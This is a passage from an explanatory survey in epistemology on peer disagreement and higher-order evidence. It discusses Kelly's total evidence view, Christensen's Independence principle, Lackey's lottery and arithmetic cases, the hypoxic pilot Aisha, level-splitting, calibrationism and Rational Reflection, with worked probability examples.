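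Titelbaum admits it feels preposterous for Greg to defy a thousand mathematicians, but thinks we are wrongly extending to this case the trust we place in ordinary testimony. Conciliationists cannot easily avoid his conclusion by giving up the premise that akrasia is irrational. Without that premise, Greg could rationally agree with the experts that he ought to accept Ben's answer and still believe his own.

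The step from the thousand experts back to Ben is easier to resist. The fixed point thesis rules out false beliefs about rationality, but Greg can become less sure of his answer, and less sure that the evidence entails it, without coming to believe anything false. Someone who accepts the thesis could therefore say that experts can bring Greg to suspend judgement but never to switch sides. This position is awkward, because at some point further experts would make no difference, but it is less awkward than saying that no expert ever makes a difference. Titelbaum even allows that the experts may reduce Greg's justification, as long as they never make the opposite answer better supported. If opinions come in degrees, less justification normally calls for a lower credence, and lowering his credence would be a concession to the experts.

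*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (Field 2017) questions the thesis itself. Titelbaum's most obvious explanation for the thesis is that everyone has a justification, available by reflection, for the truths about what rationality requires, and that no evidence from experience can outweigh it. Field sees no good reason to believe this. Most of the recent defenders of justification by reflection alone think that other evidence can defeat it. Titelbaum also can't appeal to obviousness, because what it is rational to believe in a particular situation is often much less obvious than a basic principle of logic. In the debate about peer disagreement, for example, the thesis implies that at least one side is being irrational, however carefully its members have argued.

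Field concedes that rejecting the thesis also has unwelcome consequences. Anyone who rejects it must accept that akrasia is sometimes rational, that the requirements of rationality do not apply to everyone, or that these requirements sometimes conflict so that nobody could satisfy them all. Titelbaum suggests the last option to readers who cannot give up their intuition about the mathematicians. Greg would then be irrational whether he ignored the mathematicians or gave way to them.

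### Advice for people who cannot tell who erred

At the restaurant, the right-reasons rule is to keep your answer if you worked it out correctly. You and your friend each think you did, so each of you will think the rule favours you. Titelbaum replies that the rule is conditional and need not settle whether you meet its condition. Similarly, if you ought to visit your aunt, you ought to buy the train ticket you need to get there. This principle can be correct even though it leaves open whether you ought to visit her. Titelbaum adds that Greg could see what the evidence entailed before he met Ben, and that Ben's opinion doesn't stop him from seeing it now.

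The reply is a fair defence of the rule's truth, but it does not help Greg apply the rule, because Ben also thinks he sees what the evidence entails. To find out which of them the rule favours, they would have to redo the calculation. If that settled the matter, they would no longer need the rule, and if it didn't, they could not use the rule to decide what to do. A teacher with the answer sheet could use the rule to grade them both. Titelbaum describes the project as evaluating states of mind, which need not lead directly to instructions.

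The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between responding reasonably to new evidence and ending up with a rational belief. Suppose Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is a burglar in the house, although he has five pets. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the burglar is downstairs. That is a reasonable response to what he found upstairs, even though his resulting belief is irrational. Ben's position could be similar. If he becomes much less confident when he learns that Greg disagrees, he has responded sensibly to the disagreement, even if the original evidence still requires him to accept Greg's answer. A defender of right reasons could therefore advise both of them to lower their confidence while they look for the error, and still hold that only Greg's original answer was rational.

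## May you rely on your original reasoning once a peer rejects it?

Suppose you work out a sum and get $43, but your friend gets $45. You can redo the sum to find the mistake, but it is harder to say whether the working you have already done gives you a reason to discount her answer. Conciliationists typically say that it does not, because they accept a principle called Independence. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* formulates this principle as a rule that you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion when deciding how far to trust the opinion of someone who disagrees with you.

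Independence is meant to block a question-begging argument: "She denies it, but it is true, so she is wrong, and I can ignore her." Anyone can use this argument against anybody, so a beginner could use it to dismiss every expert in a field. Independence also blocks the follow-up, "I took her for my peer, but she got this wrong, so she isn't one." As under Elga's rule, you may still consider circumstances such as how much wine she has drunk.

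Kelly's total evidence view and Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view fall between equal weight and steadfastness, and both conflict with Independence. On both views, a peer's dissent should often change your mind, but how much depends partly on your original reasoning.

### When opinions swamp the evidence

Kelly imagines that you and a peer have studied the same evidence about a hypothesis. Your credence in it is 0.2 and your peer's is 0.8. Kelly accepts uniqueness for the sake of argument and supposes that the evidence supports exactly 0.2, so you have read it correctly and your peer has badly misread it. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5.

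Kelly agrees that your peer should become much less confident, and he finds it plausible that you should become somewhat more confident. But he objects to requiring a change of 0.3 from each of you when only one of you made a mistake. The 0.5 depends only on the two opinions, so it would have been the same if the evidence had supported 0.8 or 0.05. In Kelly's words, the evidence "gets completely swamped by purely psychological facts" about what the two of you believe.

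Splitting the difference makes sense for someone who has heard both opinions but never seen the evidence. It can also make sense for people who no longer have their evidence. Suppose someone reads out ten three-digit numbers while you and a friend who is equally good at adding sum them in your heads. You get 5,863, she gets 5,883, and neither of you remembers the individual numbers. Kelly thinks you should split the difference, because the two totals are all you have left. If you are then given a written list of the numbers, you have the evidence again. If you went through the list together and still disagreed, which is unlikely, whoever had added correctly could reasonably be fairly confident of the answer.

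In Kelly's other main example, both peers misjudge the evidence. It supports a credence of 0.3, but yours is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.9. You meet and split the difference at 0.8. When you then compare reasons, you both give the same weak ones. On the equal weight view, 0.8 now seems reasonable for both of you, although neither of you had a good reason for such a high credence before you met. Kelly thinks that rational belief cannot be so easy to acquire.

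He adds that the problem also applies to people who have consulted nobody. If the average of three opinions settles what three peers should believe, and the average of two settles it for two, then one opinion should settle it for one person. Anyone who noticed that their credence was 0.7 would then be rational to hold it, however badly they had judged the evidence. A conciliationist can reject the extension to one person, because a peer's opinion matters as a check on your reasoning, which your own opinion cannot provide.

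A further argument compares people with instruments. Suppose you build a machine whose rain forecasts are right 70% of the time, as often as yours and your peers' are. If enough other evidence pointed to a dry day, you would discount the machine's forecast of rain. Kelly sees no reason to treat a peer's forecast differently, since it is connected to tomorrow's weather in much the same way.

### The total evidence view

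Kelly no longer holds that whoever read the evidence correctly can ignore everyone else. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture while working alone. Her proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. She then shows it to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain once the whole profession has rejected the proof, so the first colleague's verdict must count for something. If she could reasonably stay just as confident after the first rejection, she could do the same after the second, the third and every later one.

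On the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions you and your peers hold about it, and their relative weight varies from case to case. If one of you has a credence of 0.2, the other has 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.2, you should both end up between 0.2 and 0.5. If a friend says your share of the bill is $450 but the printed total is lower than that, the printed total outweighs her opinion almost completely. When a great many peers have judged the evidence, their opinions can outweigh it.

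Large numbers are strong evidence only if people formed their views independently. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford nearly all believed in a distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones. Those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Many of them had presumably picked up their view from their teachers, so counting the philosophers on either side would greatly overstate the evidence.

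Kelly's account of why a single peer should move you is less convincing. He says that two opposed opinions increase the share of your evidence that favours suspending judgement, and so pull you towards 0.5. But two equally strong opposing opinions normally cancel out, as they did in the argument for the right-reasons view, and leave the odds where the original evidence put them. Kelly's other explanation is better. A peer's dissent is a sign that you may have misread the evidence, and you cannot be certain that you read it correctly even when you did. But you then have to decide how seriously to take that sign, and Independence is a rule for deciding this.

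### Reasonable responses and unreasonable beliefs

One reply to the case of 0.7 and 0.9 is that misleading evidence is still evidence. Each peer has learned that a competent judge finds the hypothesis likely, and neither knows that the other has blundered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a logician whose proof contains a subtle error. If a capable colleague checks the proof and approves it, it may be reasonable for the logician to be quite confident in it, even though it is invalid. Similarly, Kelly thinks that if many reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, they could reasonably believe its conclusion once they learned that the others had reached it too. He and the defenders of this reply therefore disagree mainly about how much difference one peer can make.

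Christensen gives a different reply. He agrees with Kelly that the compromise at 0.8 is not a rational belief, but argues that the equal weight view is only a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. You can respond correctly to that evidence and still have an irrational belief because of an earlier mistake. Jack, for example, reasonably concluded that his burglar must be downstairs, but the burglar was imaginary. A rule about disagreement can't be expected to correct every other mistake a person has made.

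So in the case of 0.2 and 0.8, both peers respond correctly to the disagreement when they move to 0.5, but only your belief is rational. You read the original evidence properly and then took account of a misleading opinion. Your peer still has a reason to go below 0.5, because the original evidence supported 0.2.

Kelly had anticipated this reply and found it puzzling. After the meeting, you and your peer both have the original evidence, and you both know that one of you reached 0.2 from it and the other 0.8. You also both end up with a credence of 0.5. It seems strange that this credence could be reasonable for you and unreasonable for your peer.

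Christensen answers that the same fact can be a reason for doubt for one person and not for another. The drug Gargi swallowed gave her a reason to doubt her answer, but it would give none to a sober onlooker who had worked out the same problem. Similarly, your friend's getting $43 would confirm your sum, but your own getting $43 is the result that needs confirming. For you, the original evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and your peer's opinion is a reason to raise it. For your peer, the original evidence and your opinion both support 0.2. A third person who reads the evidence correctly and then hears both verdicts has one peer who agrees and one who does not, and should end up below 0.5.

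This is a good answer to the puzzle, but it limits how much guidance people can get from the equal weight view. Christensen admits that your peer may have no fully rational credence to adopt until the original mistake is corrected. The view also needs refinement, because the right response to a peer is not always to average. Suppose your credence is 0.92, after lowering it a little to allow for your own mistakes. You then learn that a peer has independently reached 0.91. Averaging would lower your credence slightly, but you should raise it, since you now have less reason to fear a mistake. This refinement does not help with Kelly's second example. Two people at 0.7 and 0.9 might each treat the other as confirmation and end up above their average of 0.8, even further from the 0.3 that the evidence supports.

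### Can you weigh your own reasoning at full strength?

Kelly also challenges the assumption that the peers start out equally justified. When you recognise that your evidence supports a conclusion, you have some justification for thinking that it does. Someone who wrongly thinks their evidence supports a conclusion has less. So the peer who read the evidence correctly is usually better justified in their view of what it supports than the peer who misread it, even if both feel equally sure. Kelly grants that nothing alerts people when they misjudge their evidence, but he denies that this makes the peers equally justified.

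Christensen has a strong argument that even a moderate critic must set some reasoning aside. Suppose you and your friend agree about the total on the bill, and you have correctly calculated your share as $43. Given the total, the tip and the rounding, $43 must be right. If you give that calculation its full weight against your friend's opinion, her opinion should make no difference, and neither should the opinions of a thousand mathematicians. Kelly does not want that result, and to avoid it, you have to set your calculation at least partly aside while you consider whether you made a mistake.

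Kelly concedes that it is unclear how his view applies to calculation, because it is unclear what counts as mathematical evidence. He could say that the working supports $43 only as strongly as you can see that it does. But this strength would have to depend on how likely you are to make mistakes, and you cannot estimate that likelihood by assuming you made none. Christensen thinks the same point applies outside mathematics, and to signs of error other than disagreement.

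### Two plus two, and a lottery ticket

On Lackey's view, the effect of a disagreement depends on how well justified you were beforehand. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lackey and Harry, a colleague of six years, are working out how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday. Lackey says that since 2 + 2 = 4, there will be four of them. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4.

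Lackey thinks she should not become less confident, although she agrees that the friends at the restaurant should. She was extremely well justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4, so Harry's denial suggests that something has gone badly wrong with one of them. She also has what she calls personal information. She knows that she is alert and sincere, and she cannot be as sure that Harry is. He is therefore more likely to be the one with the problem, and she can stop treating him as a peer on this question.

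Almost everyone agrees with this verdict, including Christensen, who denies that it conflicts with Independence. Suppose you work out your share of the bill on paper, check it, then redo it several times on a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to do the same but announces $45. Two people this careful will almost never sincerely give different answers, so one of you is probably joking, lying, drugged or seriously unwell. You can rule out most of these possibilities more easily for yourself than for your friend, so your answer is more likely to be right.

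This argument doesn't depend on the answer being $43, so you could have gone through it before the bill arrived. It relies on facts about your reasoning, such as how often you checked it, but not on the reasoning itself. It also explains why personal information is almost useless when both friends do the sum once in their heads. An ordinary slip is then by far the most likely explanation of the disagreement, and feeling alert doesn't show that you avoided one.

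If Christensen is right, a strong prior justification matters only when it comes from an unusually reliable way of answering the disputed question. A lottery case supports this. Your friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. To find out whether it has won, you have to add three six-digit numbers printed on the ticket and compare the total with the winning number. You add them, find no match, and are now more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket has lost. Your friend then adds them and says that it has won. You should now become much less confident that it has lost.

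Suppose each of you adds wrongly 1% of the time, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. The ticket may have won, which had a one-in-a-million chance, and you added wrongly. Or it may have lost, and your friend added wrongly and happened to get the winning number, which also had a one-in-a-million chance. These possibilities are equally likely, so you should be about 50% confident that the ticket won. This holds only if you can rule out a joke. If your friend would falsely announce a win even once in 10,000 tickets, a joke would be far more likely than a win.

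Lackey could reply that almost all of your justification came from the odds, which your friend accepts too, and that only justification for the disputed step should count. Her view would then give the right verdict on the ticket, but it would be very close to Christensen's.

In *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Besong objects that Lackey's view, on its most straightforward reading, would permit dogmatism. You always know more about your own state of mind than about anyone else's, so this personal information would settle in your favour any peer dispute in which your belief was highly justified. Christensen's account is less exposed to this objection because it gives personal information an important role only when an ordinary mistake is very unlikely.

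### What do you have to set aside?

Independence is easy to apply to a sum but hard to state precisely. If you set aside only the disputed conclusion, you could still say, "Our shares come to $42.87 before rounding, so $45 must be wrong", which does not mention $43 but begs the question just as badly. Setting aside everything that supports your conclusion would remove too much, because on some accounts of evidence nearly all of your beliefs support one another to some degree, and without them you could not judge your friend's reliability at all.

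Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the disputed reasoning. If your friend agrees that the shares come to $42.87 before rounding up to the nearest dollar, but still insists that the answer is $45, you may rely on the step you agree on. Given that step, her answer is so strange that it resembles Harry's. It is unclear how the suggestion applies to steps you two have never discussed.

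In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer points out that the phrase "the reasoning behind your initial belief" is also ambiguous. It could mean a particular episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning. If you have to set aside only the episode, you could redo the sum after hearing your friend's answer and rely on the new result, but if you have to set aside the type, you couldn't rely on a result reached by the same steps. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's wording and to a broader version, and defends a third version that avoids them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if every version failed, it would not follow that you can keep your original belief when a peer disagrees.

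The encyclopedia reports that Kelly (2013) tests Independence with the case of a Holocaust denier. You have a great deal of evidence that the Holocaust happened, and the denier is grossly ignorant of that evidence. Under Independence, you may not use your reasons for believing in the Holocaust to discount the denier's opinion. Kelly doubts that you have much else to use, yet it would be absurd to become much less confident because of the denier.

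A conciliationist can answer that the denier's ignorance gives you a reason to discount their view that is independent of your original reasoning. You can know, without relying on what the books say, that you have read widely on the subject and the denier has not, just as you can know that you checked a sum five times. This answer is good when the denier's ignorance is plain. It is weaker against a denier who has read the same books and says that the documents are forgeries and the historians are lying, because that denier also disputes much of what you would use to show that you are better informed.

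### When the other person rejects nearly everything

A similar difficulty arises when one person disagrees with you repeatedly. Suppose you think another student in your meteorology seminar is about as reliable as you are, but over time you disagree with him about two dozen unrelated claims. Kelly thinks that if you really have judged the evidence better, you can reasonably conclude that he is not your peer after all. He thinks Elga's argument against bootstrapping wrongly rules this out.

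Christensen agrees that you can stop treating the student as a peer, but thinks you can do so without relying on your reasoning about the disputed claims. In his model, you have an almanac and good reason to think it is right 98% of the time. Of the other almanacs, 99% are equally good, but 1% come from a terrible publisher and are right only 1% of the time. A stranger's almanac contradicts yours.

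If the entries are answers to yes-or-no questions and the errors are independent, a single contradiction should lower your confidence in your almanac's answer from 98% to 60%. But good almanacs almost never contradict each other many times in a row, so after 17 contradictions in 17 questions, you can be practically certain that the stranger has a bad one. Your confidence in your almanac's first answer should then be above 99.9%, higher than the 98% you started with. You can reach this conclusion without assuming that any particular answer is right, as long as you were more confident at the start that your own almanac was good than that the stranger's was.

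Christensen then considers a man in a foil hat who rejects that assumption too. The man says most people are deluded and only people in foil hats can think straight. He says he learned this from Elvis Presley, whose face appeared in his waffle that morning. This obviously shouldn't trouble you. But you can no longer appeal to your own sanity, because he disputes it, and Independence seems to prevent you from using anything he disputes.

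Independence says how to assess the man's reliability, but not what to do with the assessment. For that, you need a second principle, and Christensen compares two:

- You must revise your belief unless you have independent reason to think that you are better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly.
- You must revise your belief only to the extent that you have independent reason to think that the other person is as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly.

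The first principle leads to scepticism. If someone disputes nearly all of your beliefs, you have almost nothing left to reason from that is independent of the dispute. You therefore have no independent reason to trust yourself over them, and the principle requires you to revise nearly everything. To avoid this, you would need an answer to the sceptic that did not rely on anything the sceptic doubts, and no such answer is known.

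The second principle has no such consequence. If you have almost no independent evidence, you have no good reason to think that the man in the foil hat is as reliable as you are, so you need not change your mind. The same is true when you disagree with a Holocaust denier who rejects the documents and the historians along with the conclusion. At the restaurant, by contrast, you have years of evidence that your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are, so you should become much less confident in your answer. Katia Vavova defends a similar principle, on which you must revise your belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken.

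The second principle is better, but it weakens the case for treating people you know nothing about as peers. Suppose you disagree with your neighbour about property taxes and cannot tell which of you is better placed to judge. The first principle requires you to revise your belief, because you have no independent reason to trust yourself over her. Under the second, how much you should revise it depends on how much reason you have to trust her judgement. You may have some, since most people who pay property taxes know a little about them, but you have much less than Danny has to trust Janice's.

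## What should you do with evidence that your own reasoning is unreliable?

A peer's disagreement is one possible sign that you have made a mistake. Tiredness, drugs and bias are others, and philosophers often prefer to study these because they involve one person and one body of evidence. Their standard example is a pilot at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed.

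In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough. She has reasoned correctly, and her evidence supports this conclusion to degree 0.99. Then she notices how high she is flying. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

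It would be reckless of Aisha to fly out over the Pacific as if nothing had changed, so it seems she should now be much less confident. But her altitude isn't evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, and the gauges read the same as before.

### Why hypoxia is not like a red light

If you believe a wall is red because it looks red, and then learn that a red light is shining on it, you should become less confident. But you can still think your original belief was reasonable, since you didn't know about the light. Aisha cannot say this about her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) points out in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* that evidence of a reasoning failure is evidence that the belief was never justified.

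The red light also breaks the connection between how the wall looks and what colour it is, whereas hypoxia leaves the connection between the gauges and the fuel intact. Ye (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, illustrates this with a detective who thinks Jack's guilt is the best explanation of some fingerprints. If the detective learns that somebody planted the fingerprints, Jack's guilt is no longer the best explanation. If the detective instead learns that they have taken a drug that makes people's verdicts on murders as random as coin tosses, the fingerprints are still as good a clue as before, but the detective can't be trusted to interpret them.

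Joshua DiPaolo notes a further difference. The red light would give you no reason to doubt a belief that the wall is not red, but the risk of hypoxia would have given Aisha just as much reason to doubt her conclusion if she had decided she was short of fuel.

Ye presents the puzzle as a clash between two plausible principles. The first is that a belief is rational if and only if your total evidence supports it. The second is that it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that you reached it by an unreliable process. Aisha's total evidence seems to support both that she has enough fuel and that her reasoning is unreliable. Believing both would violate the second principle, and giving up either would violate the first.

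### Three responses

Philosophers who accept higher-order defeat think that the warning removes Aisha's justification for her belief, so she should lower her confidence to about 0.5. Ye compares evidence to a knife. You should not use a broken knife, but you also should not use a good one if you have been warned that your hands are about to shake uncontrollably, even if the warning is false. Similarly, Aisha should not rely on her evidence, even if it is good, when she has reason to think she will misuse it.

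The drawback of this response is that Aisha has to set aside good evidence. If her gauges and maps logically guaranteed that she had enough fuel, they would still guarantee it after the warning, so she would be suspending judgement about something her evidence entails. Christensen accepts this. He thinks Aisha will violate some requirement of rationality whatever she does, and that lowering her confidence is the best she can do.

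Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that such warnings are also predictably misleading. On 99 out of 100 flights like this one, the answer the evidence supports will be true, so a pilot who always believed it would do much better than one who retreated to 0.5. Schoenfield responds by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave home at 10:30 and always run late, leaving at 10:30 is the best plan to follow, but you should plan to leave at 10:00. Similarly, believing what the gauges support is an excellent plan for anyone who carries it out, but at Aisha's altitude, half the pilots who adopt it will end up believing the opposite. Horowitz objects that if plans are judged by their results, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might count as a requirement of rationality.

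On a level-splitting view, Aisha should keep her high confidence that she has enough fuel but doubt that her evidence supports that confidence. Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson defend views of this kind. Such a view takes all of Aisha's evidence into account, since the gauges determine what she believes about the fuel and the altitude determines what she believes about her reasoning. But it means akrasia can be rational, and Horowitz argues that this would allow Aisha to build a false record of success.

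Suppose Aisha makes ten such flights and begins 95% sure that hypoxia reduces her to guessing. Each time she works out an answer, remains almost certain of it, and counts it as a success. A guesser would get all ten right about one time in 1,000, while a pilot who was right 99% of the time would do so about nine times in ten. Aisha could therefore become about 98% sure that hypoxia does not affect her, without checking how much fuel was left. This is as absurd as the bootstrapping in Elga's horse races. Level-splitters must explain why she may be nearly certain of each answer but may not conclude from those answers that hypoxia does not affect her.

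The remaining option is to dismiss the warning and stay confident both that there is enough fuel and that the evidence supports this. Declan Smithies argues that an ideally rational person is never mistaken or uncertain about what rationality requires, so no warning could make it rational to doubt what the evidence supports. Titelbaum reaches a similar position by arguing that akrasia is irrational. Dismissing the warning avoids akrasia but looks dogmatic, especially if Aisha has passengers. Smithies accepts that ordinary people cannot track their evidence well enough to meet the ideal, and he thinks the best Aisha can do is be akratic. His view of real pilots is therefore close to level-splitting, and Horowitz's objection applies to it too.

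### Lasonen-Aarnio's regress

Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument against defeat starts from the idea that rational beliefs come from following correct rules. Suppose one of these rules is to believe whatever your evidence strongly supports. Aisha's evidence still strongly supports the claim that she has enough fuel, so she ought to believe it. If the warning defeats her belief, another correct rule must require her to suspend judgement, and she cannot follow both rules.

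The obvious solution is to add an exception, so that the rule becomes "believe what your evidence strongly supports, unless you have reason to think that you have misjudged it". Lasonen-Aarnio replies that Aisha could also get evidence that she has misapplied the new rule, or that the new rule is incorrect. If such evidence defeats beliefs, the new rule needs an exception too, and so does every rule that replaces it.

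Ranking the rules, so that the rule about warnings overrides the rule about gauges, leads to a similar regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasonen-Aarnio argues that evidence of error could also defeat the higher rule and whatever rule determines the ranking. Either the series never ends or it ends with a rule that no evidence can defeat. But if such a rule is possible, it might as well be the original rule about gauges.

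She also considers a single "Über-rule" that specifies the right response to every possible situation, taking every possible warning into account. It would need no added exceptions, but it would be far too complex for anyone to grasp. Conee (2021) calls this reasoning forceful and summarises it as the claim that such a rule could not guide us, although guiding us is an essential function of epistemic rules.

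The regress shows that a defender of defeat has to stop somewhere, but not that they have to stop at the first rule. Similarly, a legal system needs a court whose decisions are final, but this doesn't mean every trial court's decisions should be. A defender could say that complicated calculations are open to this kind of doubt while some very basic inferences are not. That would explain why Aisha should give way, but the defender would still have to say which inferences are basic and why.

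Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that there is something wrong with a pilot who ignores the warning. Her explanation is that the pilot shows a bad disposition, meaning a tendency that does badly across the range of cases in which it operates. People who keep their beliefs whatever they learn about their own reliability will keep a great many false ones. It would be better to give up a belief only when the warning was correct, but she argues that this is not normally possible for human beings. As Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, reports, she compares it to a climber who double-checks the equipment only after making an error. Such a climber would have to be sensitive to an error that had gone undetected. (Agolli argues that some AI agents might be able to do something like this.)

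In *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible*, Lasonen (2026) develops this into feasibilism, a general theory on which people should manifest the best dispositions available to beings like us. She applies it to choices and actions as well as beliefs. Feasibilism makes level-splitting easier to accept because it explains why we would criticise Aisha for flying on. But Aisha wants to know what to do about the warning, and the advice to be the kind of pilot who heeds warnings is more useful for that than the verdict that her belief is still justified.

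### Matching confidence to reliability

If Aisha should lower her confidence, the next question is by how much. Calibrationism is the view that your confidence in a conclusion should match your expected reliability in reaching it. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, states a simple version:

If p is your judgement and r is your expected reliability, your credence in p should be r.

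Here your "judgement" is the answer that seems most likely to you on the first-order evidence alone. Independence requires you to estimate r without relying on the reasoning in question. For Aisha, r is 0.5, so her credence that she has enough fuel should fall from 0.99 to 0.5.

The rule also applies to less dramatic cases. Suppose an airline checks 1,000 fuel calculations that pilots made at a lower altitude and finds that 800 were correct. A pilot who knows only this about her reliability at that altitude should have a credence of 0.8 in her answer, however obvious it seems. The rule can also raise confidence. If a timid pilot usually has a credence of about 0.7 in her answers but has been right 95% of the time, she should raise it to 0.95.

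Yoaav Isaacs argues that calibrationism is fallacious because it leaves out base rates, or how likely each answer was before anyone did the calculation. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 flights have enough fuel, and that pilots judge correctly 80% of the time whether or not there is enough. They will judge that there is enough on 720 of the 900 flights that have it and on 20 of the 100 that don't. A judgement that there is enough is therefore right 720 times out of 740, or about 97% of the time, while a judgement that there is not enough is right only 80 times out of 260, or about 31%. Under calibrationism, a pilot should have a credence of 0.8 in either judgement. If she judged that there was not enough, she would then be fairly sure that she was short of fuel when she probably had plenty.

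The general formula, for a yes-or-no question on which you are equally reliable whichever answer is true, is:

P_new(p) = P_old(p) × r / [P_old(p) × r + (1 − P_old(p)) × (1 − r)]

If r is 0.5, the new probability is the same as the old one. If a pilot was 80% sure she had enough fuel before she looked at the gauges, and then learns that she can interpret them no better than chance, she should go back to being 80% sure. As Bradley notes, Isaacs accepts that the simple rule works when the starting probability is 0.5 and reliability does not depend on which answer is true. The rule gives the right result in Aisha's case if we assume that she began at 0.5.

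I think Isaacs's objection refutes the simple rule but not the idea behind it. If r is how often pilots are right when they reach this particular answer, it already reflects the base rate, and calibrating to it gives 97% and 31%.

### What you judged, or what the evidence supports?

The rule tells you to start from your own judgement, which may be mistaken. A different version of calibrationism starts from what the evidence really supports:

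If p is what your first-order evidence best supports and r is your expected reliability, your credence in p should be r.

Bradley compares the two versions to the instructions "make your best attempt at multiplying 5 and 6" and "correctly multiply 5 and 6". People who make no mistakes will do the same thing under either instruction. In *Respecting all the evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz (2015) defend a principle of the second kind, which they call Evidential Calibration. It requires people to respond correctly to their first-order evidence but allows them to be rationally uncertain about what to believe.

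At Aisha's altitude the two versions give the same result, since a credence of 0.5 in one answer means a credence of 0.5 in the other. They give different results at the lower altitude, where r is 0.8. Suppose a pilot there has good evidence that she has enough fuel, but misreads it and judges that she is short. She should be 80% confident that she is short if she calibrates to her judgement, but 80% confident that she has enough if she calibrates to the evidence.

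Schoenfield argues that neither version is satisfactory, building on Kelly's objections to the equal weight view. If pilots calibrate to their judgements, a pilot who has badly misread her gauges can become rational just by adopting a credence of 0.8 in the wrong answer. If they calibrate to the evidence, this pilot cannot follow the rule, because she is mistaken about what the gauges support. And a pilot who can tell what the gauges support seems to have no reason to stop at 0.8.

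The second half of this dilemma is less convincing than the first. A pilot who has judged her evidence correctly may not be sure that she did, which gives her a good reason to stop at 0.8. But the rule still gives no usable advice to a pilot who has judged it wrongly. A calibrationist can reply to the first half, as Christensen did for the equal weight view, that a pilot who calibrates to a bad judgement has responded properly to her track record but still has an irrational belief.

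Bradley thinks that all these principles are correct in different contexts, because "ought" has different meanings. If Bernard's glass contains petrol but he has good reason to think it is gin, in one sense he ought to drink it and in another he ought not to. Similarly, Aisha ought to be confident that she has enough fuel relative to her first-order evidence alone, but her credence ought to be 0.5 relative to her judgement and what she knows about her reliability. This explains why both verdicts are tempting, but Aisha still has to choose between flying on to Hawaii and turning back. Bradley allows that people can still disagree about what to do, and associates calibrating to one's judgement with deciding how to proceed from one's present beliefs, which is what Aisha has to do.

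Ye proposes another version, Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism, and argues that it avoids the difficulties of the traditional one. A simple model shows why discounting evidence might help where setting credences directly does not. Suppose Aisha starts at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the gauges would normally multiply those odds by 99. If she is no better than chance at reading them, she should discount them completely and stay at 4 to 1. Her credence then reflects the base rate, as it should. It also makes no difference whether she read the gauges correctly, because she would give either reading no weight. If she should discount the evidence only partially, however, it matters whether she discounts it as she read it or as it really is.

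### Can you treat your own mind as an instrument?

The formula with r treats Aisha's reasoning like a thermometer or a fuel gauge. If an instrument turns out to be useless, you go back to what you thought before you consulted it. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield asks whether this model can explain what happens when people doubt that they have judged their evidence rationally.

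Most Bayesians assume that, before take-off, an ideally rational pilot already knows how likely she would be to have enough fuel given any set of gauge readings. She also knows that the state of her brain during the flight will not affect the amount of fuel. On these assumptions, she should plan to ignore any warning about hypoxia. In the instrument model, she learns what the readings support only by reasoning about them during the flight, which avoids this difficulty.

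Schoenfield argues that the model then leads to a contradiction. Suppose Aisha's reasoning is an instrument for determining whether the readings support "enough fuel". If learning that the instrument is useless should return her credence on that question to 0.5, it must have started at 0.5. But if it was rational for her to be undecided about whether the readings supported "enough fuel" or the opposite, it was also rational for her to be undecided about the fuel, given those readings. So the readings alone did not support "enough fuel", although by stipulation they did.

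Aisha could reply that the readings support "enough fuel" only when combined with the fact that she judged that they do. But then her judgement was false, because it was about the readings alone, and she would know this if she thought it through. In the model, rationality is both what the instrument measures and the standard for using it, and Schoenfield concludes that it cannot be both.

Schoenfield's tentative solution is to distinguish two kinds of credence. Aisha's instantaneous credence is what she would say if asked on the spot, and her reflective credence is what she would say after thinking it through. When she first sees the gauges, her instantaneous credence is 0.5. She then reasons, discovers her reflective credence, and normally defers to it. Once she learns about the hypoxia, she no longer trusts opinions she forms by reflecting at that altitude, so she goes back to 0.5. On this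 account, Aisha is uncertain about how reliable her reflection is, not about what rationality requires. Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of what people do when they respond to such warnings, and does not claim that it describes an ideally rational person.

### Should you defer to what is rational?

Some philosophers think that Aisha's confidence should depend on what she thinks it is rational to believe, and not on how reliable she is. The best-known principle of this kind is Rational Reflection:

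Cr(A, given that Pr(A) = n) = n

Cr is your credence and Pr is the credence that is rational for you to have. If you learned that the rational credence in A was 0.9, your credence in A should be 0.9. If you are unsure which credence is rational, yours should be an average of the credences that might be, weighted by how likely you think each is to be the rational one. Aisha thinks there is a 50% chance that her first-order evidence makes 0.99 rational and a 50% chance that it makes 0.01 rational, so her credence should be 0.5. In her case, the principle gives the same result as calibrationism.

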